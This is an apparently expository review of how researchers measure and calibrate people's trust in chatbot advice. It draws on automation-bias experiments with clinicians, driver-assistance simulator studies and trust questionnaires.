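# Measuring and calibrating user trust in conversational AI advice

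## What it means for trust in a chatbot to be calibrated

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how accurate the system is. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea for people who supervise machines in cockpits and control rooms. Researchers now apply it to conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary language. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. People who ask an assistant for advice can follow a false answer or reject a true one. Making them more suspicious of every answer tends to reduce the first error but increase the second, so the harder aim is to help them tell good answers from bad.

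Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a headache on a Sunday evening and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. The right answer is no, unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. She does not know this, and a wrong reply would look much like a right one. The pharmacy is shut, and she has thrown away the leaflets.

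Many people ask chatbots questions like this. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 20% said they use them for medical advice. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked about eight specific health reasons instead of one general one and found a higher share, 34%. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence that the information is accurate, since the woman with the headache would probably find a clear wrong answer just as helpful as a clear right one.

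### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in machines, drawing on research into trust between people and into how operators use automatic equipment. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Both uncertainty and vulnerability are necessary, because a user who already knows the answer, or who has nothing to lose from a wrong one, doesn't need to trust anyone.

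Reliance is what the user does. The woman may take the ibuprofen, not take it, or adapt the advice and take half a tablet. Earlier writers had often conflated reliance with trust, defining trust as a willingness to take a risk, or even as the act of taking it. Lee and See separated them using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They did so because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability also affect what people do with a machine, and equating trust with behaviour would count all of these as trust. The woman might believe the chatbot completely but take nothing because she has no ibuprofen, or doubt it but take the tablet because the pain is bad and there is nobody else to ask.

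Financial advice offers an example of the gap. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reported a survey by the polling company Gallup in which 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. About three-quarters of adults had sought guidance of some kind, so the AI users come to roughly one adult in seven. Yet only 3% of all adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money. Even if every one of those confident people were also a user, most users would still be consulting a source that they did not trust very far. (Consulting is a weaker thing than following, and the survey did not ask who acted on the answers.)

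Finally, trustworthiness is a property of the system. For the woman's purposes, it is how often the chatbot is right about questions like hers, regardless of her opinion of it. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe calibration as the accuracy of a trust judgment, or how closely a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness.

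### Misuse, disuse and the ability to tell answers apart

Lee and See drew this as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above it and leads to misuse, where people rely on a system when they should not. Distrust lies below it and leads to disuse, where people reject help the system could have given. The terms misuse and disuse come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. For advice, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

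Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, apply the scheme to language models, whose "hallucinations" are false statements that sound plausible. They prefer the word "undertrust" to "distrust" because it draws attention to the opportunities that an overcautious user misses. If the chatbot wrongly approves the ibuprofen and the woman takes it, she may bleed. But if it correctly tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and he dismisses the advice as too careful, he may come to greater harm.

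Matching trust to capability on average is not enough, though, because a user can do that without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One user follows 80 of the answers but can't tell which are right, so she follows about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A second user follows exactly the 80 right answers. Both follow the advice 80% of the time, which matches the assistant's accuracy, and both might report the same level of trust to a researcher. Only the second user shows discrimination, the ability to follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

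Suppose a warning above every answer makes the first user follow only half of what she reads, again regardless of quality. She now follows 10 wrong answers instead of 16, but she also rejects 40 right ones instead of 16. A study that counted only the wrong answers she followed would report a success. Whether she is better off depends on what she does when she rejects an answer. Asking a pharmacist takes time, but going back to her own guess may be much worse for her.

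Lee and See used a related concept, resolution, to describe how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. They also cited an early hint that a trusting disposition need not mean poor judgement. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, but said the idea needed more study. A single result like this is weak evidence, but it does count against treating lower trust as better calibration.

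Calibrated trust is different from model calibration, which is the match between the confidence stated in a model's answers and how often those answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of a large batch of answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. Users can still ignore or misread the stated confidence. Conversely, someone who has checked a chatbot's recipes for a year may have well-calibrated trust in its cooking advice even if its answers never include a confidence level. Scoring either kind of calibration requires data on many answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

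### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. It occurs when a person lets an automated recommendation replace their own search for and weighing of evidence. Researchers have found it in clinicians, and have found over-reliance more broadly in drivers. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of error it can cause when software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor leaves out a harmless medicine because the software flagged it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when the software misses a dangerous interaction and the doctor prescribes both drugs.

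Both errors can happen in a conversation. The woman commits the first if the chatbot approves the ibuprofen and she takes it despite a warning on the box. She commits the second if she mentioned warfarin ten minutes earlier, now asks only how much ibuprofen an adult can take, and gets a correct dose with no mention of bleeding, which she takes to mean that the drug is safe for her, so she doesn't look at the box. An alert system checks for a defined set of dangers, but a chatbot user rarely has such a list, so it is hard to know what the absence of a warning means.

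Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a person shows automation bias only if contradicting evidence is within reach, which is why the warning on the box matters. If the woman in the original case, who has no leaflet or pharmacist, follows a false answer, she over-relies on the chatbot but does not show automation bias by that standard. If she has a leaflet in the drawer and follows the answer without opening it, she shows what they call the weak form, which is following the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence. If she reads the leaflet and follows the chatbot anyway, she shows the strong form.

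Researchers disagree about why people rely too much on automated advice. Some think people use it to save mental effort, and others think people overestimate the system's ability. The findings that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise suggest that the cause depends on how hard the advice is to check. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that a belief in the superior judgement of computers predicted commission errors only weakly, while their earlier work had found a strong link in a task where all the relevant information was easy to access. If that pattern holds for chatbots, correcting people's beliefs about the technology will help most when they already have the contrary evidence in front of them. People who would have to look for that evidence may need an easier way to check.

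Researchers have also studied the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to discount or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human judgement. The best-known demonstration is by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). Algorithm appreciation, a term from a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore, is the tendency to prefer advice from an algorithm to the same advice from a person. Which tendency people show depends partly on the task, since they accept algorithms more readily for technical questions than for moral or emotional ones. It also depends on experience. According to Lucas and colleagues, people who have not yet seen a machine fail commonly assume that it is perfect, and an error destroys that faith. The same user could therefore show appreciation in the first week and aversion after the first bad mistake. Errors seem to reduce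 trust in chatbots less consistently. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations and trust. Of the chatbot users among them, 49% said that their trust had not changed, while 31% described a significant loss.

### What is different about a conversation

Lee and See wrote mainly about automation with a well-defined job. A chatbot gives drug advice, drafts letters, explains tax rules and suggests names for a dog, and it may be excellent at one of these and poor at another. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that follows such differences. A driver can learn to trust the cruise control and doubt the parking sensor because each has its own switch and its own way of failing. This is harder with a chatbot, because the user types every question into the same box and gets every reply in the same voice. After getting twenty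 good letters, a user can very naturally assume that the chatbot's advice about warfarin is good too, though the letters are only evidence of how well it writes letters. Trust can also go out of date, since companies often replace the model without changing the chatbot's name, and a user's experience from last year may then lead them to trust the new model too much or too little.

The writing also gives users little indication of whether an answer is true. Older machines often failed visibly, with an error code or a blank display, whereas a language model can produce a false answer as fluently as a true one. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found well-structured, fluent text more trustworthy whether or not it was accurate. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) quotes the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar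 on another reason for misplaced trust, which is that a reply to a user's exact question seems tailored.

Users can question a chatbot about its advice, which they cannot do with an alert. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes conventional decision support as transactional, meaning that the system produces an output and the clinician accepts, rejects or modifies it. The woman with the headache can ask the chatbot why, add that she is 70 and takes warfarin every day, or say that a friend told her the opposite. New details may well improve the answer. Asking "are you sure?" is a weaker test, because the second reply comes from the same model and can repeat the same mistake.

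She may never learn whether the answer was right. Lee and See held that trust in a machine rests partly on its record of performance and partly on an understanding of how it works and what its designers built it for. Users can judge that record only if they can see the errors. If the chatbot wrongly approves the ibuprofen, she will most likely take one dose, feel better, sleep well and remember the false answer as a good one. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of the chatbot users had noticed a hallucination, 14% could not tell, and 18% said they had never met one, though some of that 18% had presumably met one and missed it.

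Without a reliable record, some people adjust their trust to the stakes instead. One participant told Ryser and colleagues, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". When the answer had to be correct, the same person's trust fell to 70 or 80%. Ryser and colleagues count this as a form of calibration, which stretches Lee and See's term, because a chatbot does not become less accurate when the question matters more. The habit is still sensible because it changes how sure the woman needs to be before she swallows the tablet, but it doesn't help her tell whether the answer is true.

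## Experiments with clinicians and drivers, and what carries over to dialogue

People who ask a chatbot about a drug rarely learn which of its answers were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can choose which answers will be wrong and observe how people respond. The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research, but the experiments closest to advice-taking come from medicine, where a case has a right answer and a wrong suggestion can lead a doctor away from it. Experiments on driver assistance add ways to measure trust from behaviour instead of self-reports.

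### Planting errors in the advice

The researcher first collects cases with a known right answer. Participants then receive an aid they have some reason to trust, either because it gives correct advice on a run of early cases or because the researcher vouches for it. Next, the researcher mixes in wrong advice without saying which advice is wrong. Finally, the researcher compares the participants' decisions with decisions made on similar cases without an aid.

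Some studies don't measure how often people make the same mistakes without the advice, so they can overstate its effect. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors agree with a wrong suggestion. If 45 of them would have made the same mistake alone, the suggestion accounts for only about 15 of the errors.

Lyell and colleagues ran the full design with 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student worked through nine invented patients in a simulated prescribing system. Each patient had a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts for three patients, and the students knew this. It flagged the dangerous medicine for another three. For the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one, so a student who followed the software would make both an omission error and a commission error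 on the same patient.

To make the alerts credible, the researchers showed students a video of them working properly. They told students that early tests had found the alerts "highly accurate", with occasional mistakes. Students were to always check the alerts against a standard drug reference built into the system, and believe the reference if the two disagreed. The table gives the share of cases in which students made each error.

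| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but wrong ones left them worse off than having no alerts. The omission errors were the more striking part of that harm. When a student entered a dangerous medicine, no warning appeared, whether the alerts were absent or faulty. Yet the same students missed the danger in half of the cases when they knew that nothing was checking their work, and in more than three-quarters when they thought something was.

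Because the students could open the drug reference with one click, these errors meet Jovchevski and colleagues' condition for automation bias. Lyell and colleagues also varied how much information each case contained and interrupted some students with a dose calculation, but neither made a detectable difference to the bias. This is a little surprising, since the prevailing view in automation research had been that the bias arises only when people juggle several tasks. It also gives no reason to think that people are safe from the bias when they ask a chatbot a single question without distractions. However, the participants were students with an average age of 24, and most rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair.

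In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested qualified specialists and built up their trust through experience. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale used to describe breast findings and guide follow-up. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

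When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for a mammogram 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on cases the software got right could not have known which of them could catch its mistakes. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that put a mammogram in too high a category, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

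The very experienced group had only five people, with an average of more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. A more serious problem is that the reported comparison includes no unaided readings, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines what they gained from right suggestions with what they lost from wrong ones. If they would have scored 60% alone, wrong advice lowered their score by 40 points; if they would have scored 40%, it lowered their score by 20.

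A smaller experiment on a different kind of scan provides the missing comparison between readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 cases under both conditions. In some cases the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm. In 30 readings of these cases, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 19 times without AI and 7 times with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

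Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experienced readers are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were not. The kind of error may explain some of the contrast. A mark on a scan points to one spot, which an expert can check and dismiss, but a category for a whole mammogram doesn't show the reader where to look. This explanation fits a 2001 study by Moberg, described in Goddard's *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), in which false marks from detection software did not mislead readers, largely because the false alarms looked unlike anything a person would have picked out.

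### How often wrong advice changes a decision

Goddard's doctoral thesis centres on a systematic review of 74 papers, selected from 13,821, that measured how people use automated advice. Only four were similar enough for their results to be pooled. Three studied doctors reading electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. The fourth studied nurses checking drug infusions for children using computer-generated or handwritten orders. All four compared people who saw wrong advice with people who saw none.

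Participants who saw wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who saw no advice. Pooling the studies with standard weights, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). This effect is much smaller than the drop in the mammography study, partly because it is measured against an unaided group. In one of the electrocardiogram studies, by Tsai and colleagues, doctors agreed with the computer's wrong reading in 93 of 180 cases, but doctors without the computer reached the same wrong reading in 78 of 180.

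Goddard considered another measure clearer still. A "negative consultation" occurs when a person has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. Four studies that recorded answers before and after consultation found this in 6% to 11% of cases. Because the researcher knows the first answer, nobody can object that the person would have been wrong anyway. (Some people do change their minds on a second look even without advice, and these studies had no control group to show how many.)

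An average improvement can conceal negative consultations, in which a user abandons a right answer for a wrong one after consulting a system. In a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, doctors who consulted a diagnostic system moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%, a net benefit of 6 percentage points. Westbrook and colleagues found in 2005 that a search system raised clinicians' correct answers from 29% to 50%, while in 7% of cases a right answer became a wrong one. An evaluation that reported only the improvement would be accurate, but it would not show designers the errors they still needed to fix.

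The harm in practice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient was affected when a radiologist in the experiment got a case wrong. Researchers must plant many errors to measure how people react to them, but measuring the balance of benefit and harm requires a real system with its real error rate. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists can evidently be prone to automation bias and still do better with AI support than without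 it.

### Planted errors from a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues applied the method to a language model in the summer of 2025. Their 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what these models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

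Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the reasoning. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the correctness of the first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

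These averages probably understate how much wrong advice lowered scores. If the scores cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, then the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician.

OpenAI has since released far stronger models than GPT-4o, but this dates the result only partly, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and the experiment tested the physicians. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people who rarely see a mistake may be no better prepared for the next one.

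It would be easy to read the trial as proof that training does not work. Sánchez explains why it cannot show that: every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. They might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial also had no group without advice, which leaves it with the same ambiguity as the mammography study. (The same researchers have since tested a prompt to be more careful, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

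Physicians can also underuse a model. Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases using ordinary resources, with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so it could give better answers than the physicians got from it. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians had written poor prompts or had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they tested neither idea. If dismissal was the cause, the physicians under-relied on the model, and an experimenter who looked only at how they responded to planted errors would miss this.

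### Reading trust from what drivers do

Clinical experiments mostly record the final decision, but eye-tracking can show where clinicians looked before making it. In one study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers fixed their eyes on these cases less and for shorter periods, so the missing prompts had affected where they looked before they reached a decision.

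Researchers on driver assistance have used gaze to measure trust for years, because the driver is supposed to watch for problems while the car steers, brakes and keeps its distance, sometimes for long stretches. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 35 people in a driving simulator who did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust in the automation checked on it less often, and checking became rarer as trust rose over the session. The researchers concluded that gaze was a more direct measure of trust than other kinds of behaviour. Unlike a questionnaire, it also gives a continuous record without interrupting the driver.

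A driver may look away because he trusts the car, because the other task is interesting or because he is tired. As Lee and See pointed out, trust can't be inferred from behaviour alone. If the automation is excellent, a driver's trust may be well calibrated even if he rarely looks up.

Researchers test whether the driver's trust is justified by staging a failure in which the automation reaches its limit, then timing how long the driver takes to resume control. A related measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. The staged failure corresponds to the planted errors in a clinical study, but the driver has only seconds to act.

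Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a driving simulator to test whether a car should display its own uncertainty. Some drivers saw a row of seven bars on the instrument panel showing how well the automation was working. When they had to take over, these drivers did so faster than drivers without the display. They also spent more time on things other than driving and trusted the system less. That combination makes sense only if the display showed them when to pay attention, so they could relax while the bars were high.

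In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues (2013) tested a simpler symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain, and varied how reliable the automation was. Drivers with the symbol had more time to collision when the automation failed, and they better understood that it could fail. They also rated their trust higher than drivers without the symbol did. The displays in the two experiments moved average trust in opposite directions, but both improved what drivers did in an emergency. From the trust ratings alone, someone could easily conclude that one display worked and the other backfired.

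In later simulator work, a visual display of uncertainty also improved takeovers, but it increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks. More recently, Jansen, Colley and colleagues studied how people respond to such displays over several days. Over three days, 50 participants watched videos of morning and evening commutes with graphics that showed the car's uncertainty about pedestrians and other vehicles. The researchers measured trust, perceived safety and mental workload. Because participants had no car to take over, the study can show whether people still respond well to the graphics after repeated use, but not whether they would brake in time.

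Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, showed a limit of gaze as a measure: drivers can look at a hazard and still fail to avoid it. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in a car whose automation was highly reliable but needed supervision. After 30 minutes of uneventful driving, the vehicle ahead changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not deal with. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

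These drivers were attentive by the usual behavioural measures. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers did not understand they needed to act, because half an hour of good performance had led them to expect the car to handle the situation. Similarly, Lyell and colleagues mention automation bias experiments in which people looked at all the information that contradicted the machine and followed the machine anyway, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Measures of checking, such as eye-tracking or mouse-click logs, can show that someone had the evidence in front of them but not how they interpreted it.

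### What carries over to dialogue

The planted-error design is easy to use with chatbots, because a researcher can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. There is also some reason to expect similar results. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by about the same amount under both labels. Over-reliance seems to come from taking advice when unsure, as people talking to a chatbot usually are, rather than from something peculiar to alerts and coloured marks on scans.

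Researchers who borrow the design should keep all of it, including the group that receives no advice, which Dratsch's and Qazi's teams both left out. They also need to mix correct answers with wrong ones, because otherwise a participant who rejects everything will score as well as one who can tell good advice from bad.

Behavioural measures carry over to dialogue with some adaptation. A driver's glance at the road corresponds roughly to a user's opening a cited source, reading the leaflet or ringing the pharmacist. Researchers can log how often people do these things and whether they do them less as trust grows. The crashes in Victor's study are a reason to record the final decision as well. A user who opens the source, skims it and still takes the ibuprofen would be logged as having checked, though a doctor would not consider that a proper check.

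Reliability thresholds are harder to transfer. A rule of thumb in automation research is that an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75% of the time can be worse than no aid. Goddard cites a 2007 paper by Madhavan that puts the threshold at 70%, below which performance gets worse or people stop using the system. People who stop using a bad aid perform as they did without it, so only those who keep following it are worse off.

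Such a threshold can be calculated from the figures in Lyell and colleagues. Let r be the share of patients for whom the alerts are correct. The students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of cases with correct alerts and 77.8% with wrong ones, so their overall rate would be 8.3r + 77.8(1 − r). This equals the unaided rate of 49.1% when r is about 0.41, so alerts that were correct for only half of the patients would still reduce dangerous prescriptions. The students left out a safe medicine in 5.3% of cases with correct alerts and 64.3% with wrong ones, which gives an overall rate of 5.3r + 64.3(1 − r). This equals the unaided rate of 7.4% only when r is about 0.96. The threshold is higher because students seldom left out a safe medicine when unaided, so correct alerts could do little to offset the many errors caused by wrong ones.

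If both errors count equally, the break-even point is about 0.67, close to the rule of thumb. But they shouldn't count equally, because one may kill the patient and the other may only delay a treatment. The threshold therefore depends on the aid, how well people would do without it, and how bad each error is.

How people react to a given error probably depends on how common errors are, which the sum also doesn't account for. Goddard's review found that users tend to trust highly but not perfectly reliable aids too much, while less reliable aids can keep users alert enough to perform better. An assistant that improves from 90% to 99% correct will make far fewer mistakes, but users may catch a smaller share of them.

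The accuracy below which a chatbot is worse than nothing therefore depends on how well the user would do alone. A pharmacist who is right about drug interactions 95% of the time has little to gain from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, unless she can tell which answers to ignore. The same assistant could considerably help the woman with the headache, who might do no better than chance on her own. For the pharmacist, the 80% would have to be the assistant's accuracy on drug interactions, not its average across all subjects.

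### Where a conversation differs from a scan or a car

In the clinical experiments, the researcher sets the question. Every radiologist sees the same mammogram and chooses from the same few categories, so a difference in accuracy must come from the advice or the reader. Chatbot users write their own questions, so if the woman leaves out the warfarin, she may get an answer that is correct for most adults and dangerous for her. It is unclear whether to score her decision to follow it as over-reliance. Follow-up questions also make users harder to compare, because two people who start with the same planted error may end up reading quite different conversations. Qazi's team avoided these problems by offering physicians a prepared recommendation for each case, which makes the trial easier to interpret but less like ordinary use.

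Some researchers have begun to study advice given during a conversation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an AI system that listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions and forming hypotheses. According to the paper, most earlier randomised evidence comes from written cases that do not change. Those cases present all their evidence at the start, whereas in a live consultation an early wrong suggestion could affect which questions the physician asks next, and so which evidence comes to light.

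Chatbot users also usually get advice at a different point in the decision. Lyell's students had already entered a prescription when an alert appeared, so they had at least a provisional view of their own. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's advice when they saw it before forming a judgement. People usually turn to a chatbot because they have no answer yet, so their situation is closer to the one in which participants deferred more.

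Chatbot advice is also harder to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something the clinician can inspect easily, such as a marked spot in a colonoscopy image, and least when it delivers a diagnosis in fluent prose, because testing a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, but it would explain both AI's success in screening and the null result in Goh's trial. Chatbots nearly always give the second kind of advice, and their users usually lack a doctor's training.

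Continuous monitoring has no real counterpart in dialogue. Drivers supervise a process that continues whether or not they watch, so it is informative when they look away. A chatbot's answer stays on the screen, and the user will certainly look at it. If she looks at it for a long time, she might doubt it, find the wording difficult or be absorbed in it. She also has as much time as she wants to check the answer, so take-over time has no obvious equivalent, and lack of time doesn't explain a failure to check.

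The largest difference is in how users learn of failures. When a car's automation misses an obstacle, the driver finds out within moments and can revise her trust before the next journey. Clinicians can lack this feedback, as Sánchez's history of the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted this software, which warned of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it every day, but they saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not see its overall record. Chatbot users see even less, since each has only her own few questions to go on.

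## Measuring trust by questionnaire and reliance by behaviour

Most surveys of trust in chatbots use questionnaires, which are inexpensive and work with any assistant. Reliance takes more effort to measure, because the researcher has to set up a decision and observe what people do with the advice. Since trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, the two methods can give different results even when both work well, and in several recent experiments the results differed.

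### What trust questionnaires record

Researchers usually start with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, some expressing trust ("The system is reliable") and others suspicion ("I am wary of the system"). Twelve statements are too many to repeat every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to three in 2025. Scores on the short form predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI system, which may differ from their actual reliance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants moved a slider every ten trials to show how far they agreed with a single statement, "I can trust the automated detection system".

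Rewording an old scale for chatbots can change what it measures. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* adapted six trust items, including "I believe that AI can provide valuable support in most situations". A student could agree with that and still doubt any particular answer, so the item is closer to measuring usefulness than trust. Both this paper and *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence* also measured dependence by questionnaire. One item in the first paper was about finding tasks harder without AI. Someone who uses a chatbot only to draft letters, and corrects every one, might score high on dependence without ever following a wrong answer.

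Other researchers have built scales for language models from scratch. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and Golino (2025) built a six-item scale that separates cognitive trust, based on judgements of competence, from affective trust, based on feeling. They validated it on 1,000 people in the US and found that those who had never used language models trusted them less than users did. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, a team in Berlin used a language model to write candidate items for a scale limited to health advice, then tested and trimmed the set with human respondents. This scale suits the woman with the headache better than a general one, because she may trust the chatbot to write letters but doubt its medical advice.

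Many of these scales borrow their structure from research on trust between people, which distinguishes competence, benevolence and integrity. *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI*, a study of adolescents, measured these with items such as "My AI is competent and effective in its interactions with me", "I believe that my AI would act in my best interest" and "My AI is truthful in its dealings with me". Respondents do not always distinguish all three. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues and found that benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so it merged them into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

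Separating competence items from emotional ones matters for calibration because only the competence items correspond in an obvious way to the assistant's accuracy. If a researcher averages all the items, the score can rise because a chatbot seems kind, even though its answers have not improved. *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* presents a 24-item questionnaire for Peruvian students devoted to emotional trust.

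Researchers often defend a trust scale with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how consistently people answer its items. Values above 0.9 are common for trust scales, but a high alpha does not show whether the trust is deserved. Researchers also cannot compare a trust score of 5.6 out of 7 with an assistant's accuracy of 80%, because the two numbers are in different units.

### Asking users to rate their own calibration

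Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea directly whether they trusted an AI system the right amount. Each person chose one system they had used and rated statements about it, including three on whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more tended to think their trust was better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.63.

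Users would need to know how accurate the system is to answer such a question correctly, and they usually don't. The woman who believes a false answer about ibuprofen will also think her trust is justified. Rehman acknowledges this, calling the measure perceived calibration and adding that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. The survey did not record which system each person had in mind, so nobody can check how accurate those systems were.

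The correlation is a reason for suspicion. Actual calibration should improve as trust rises towards a system's accuracy and worsen once trust exceeds it. It would improve steadily with trust only if almost everyone in the sample had trusted their system too little. A simpler explanation is that the items meant to measure calibration also measured trust.

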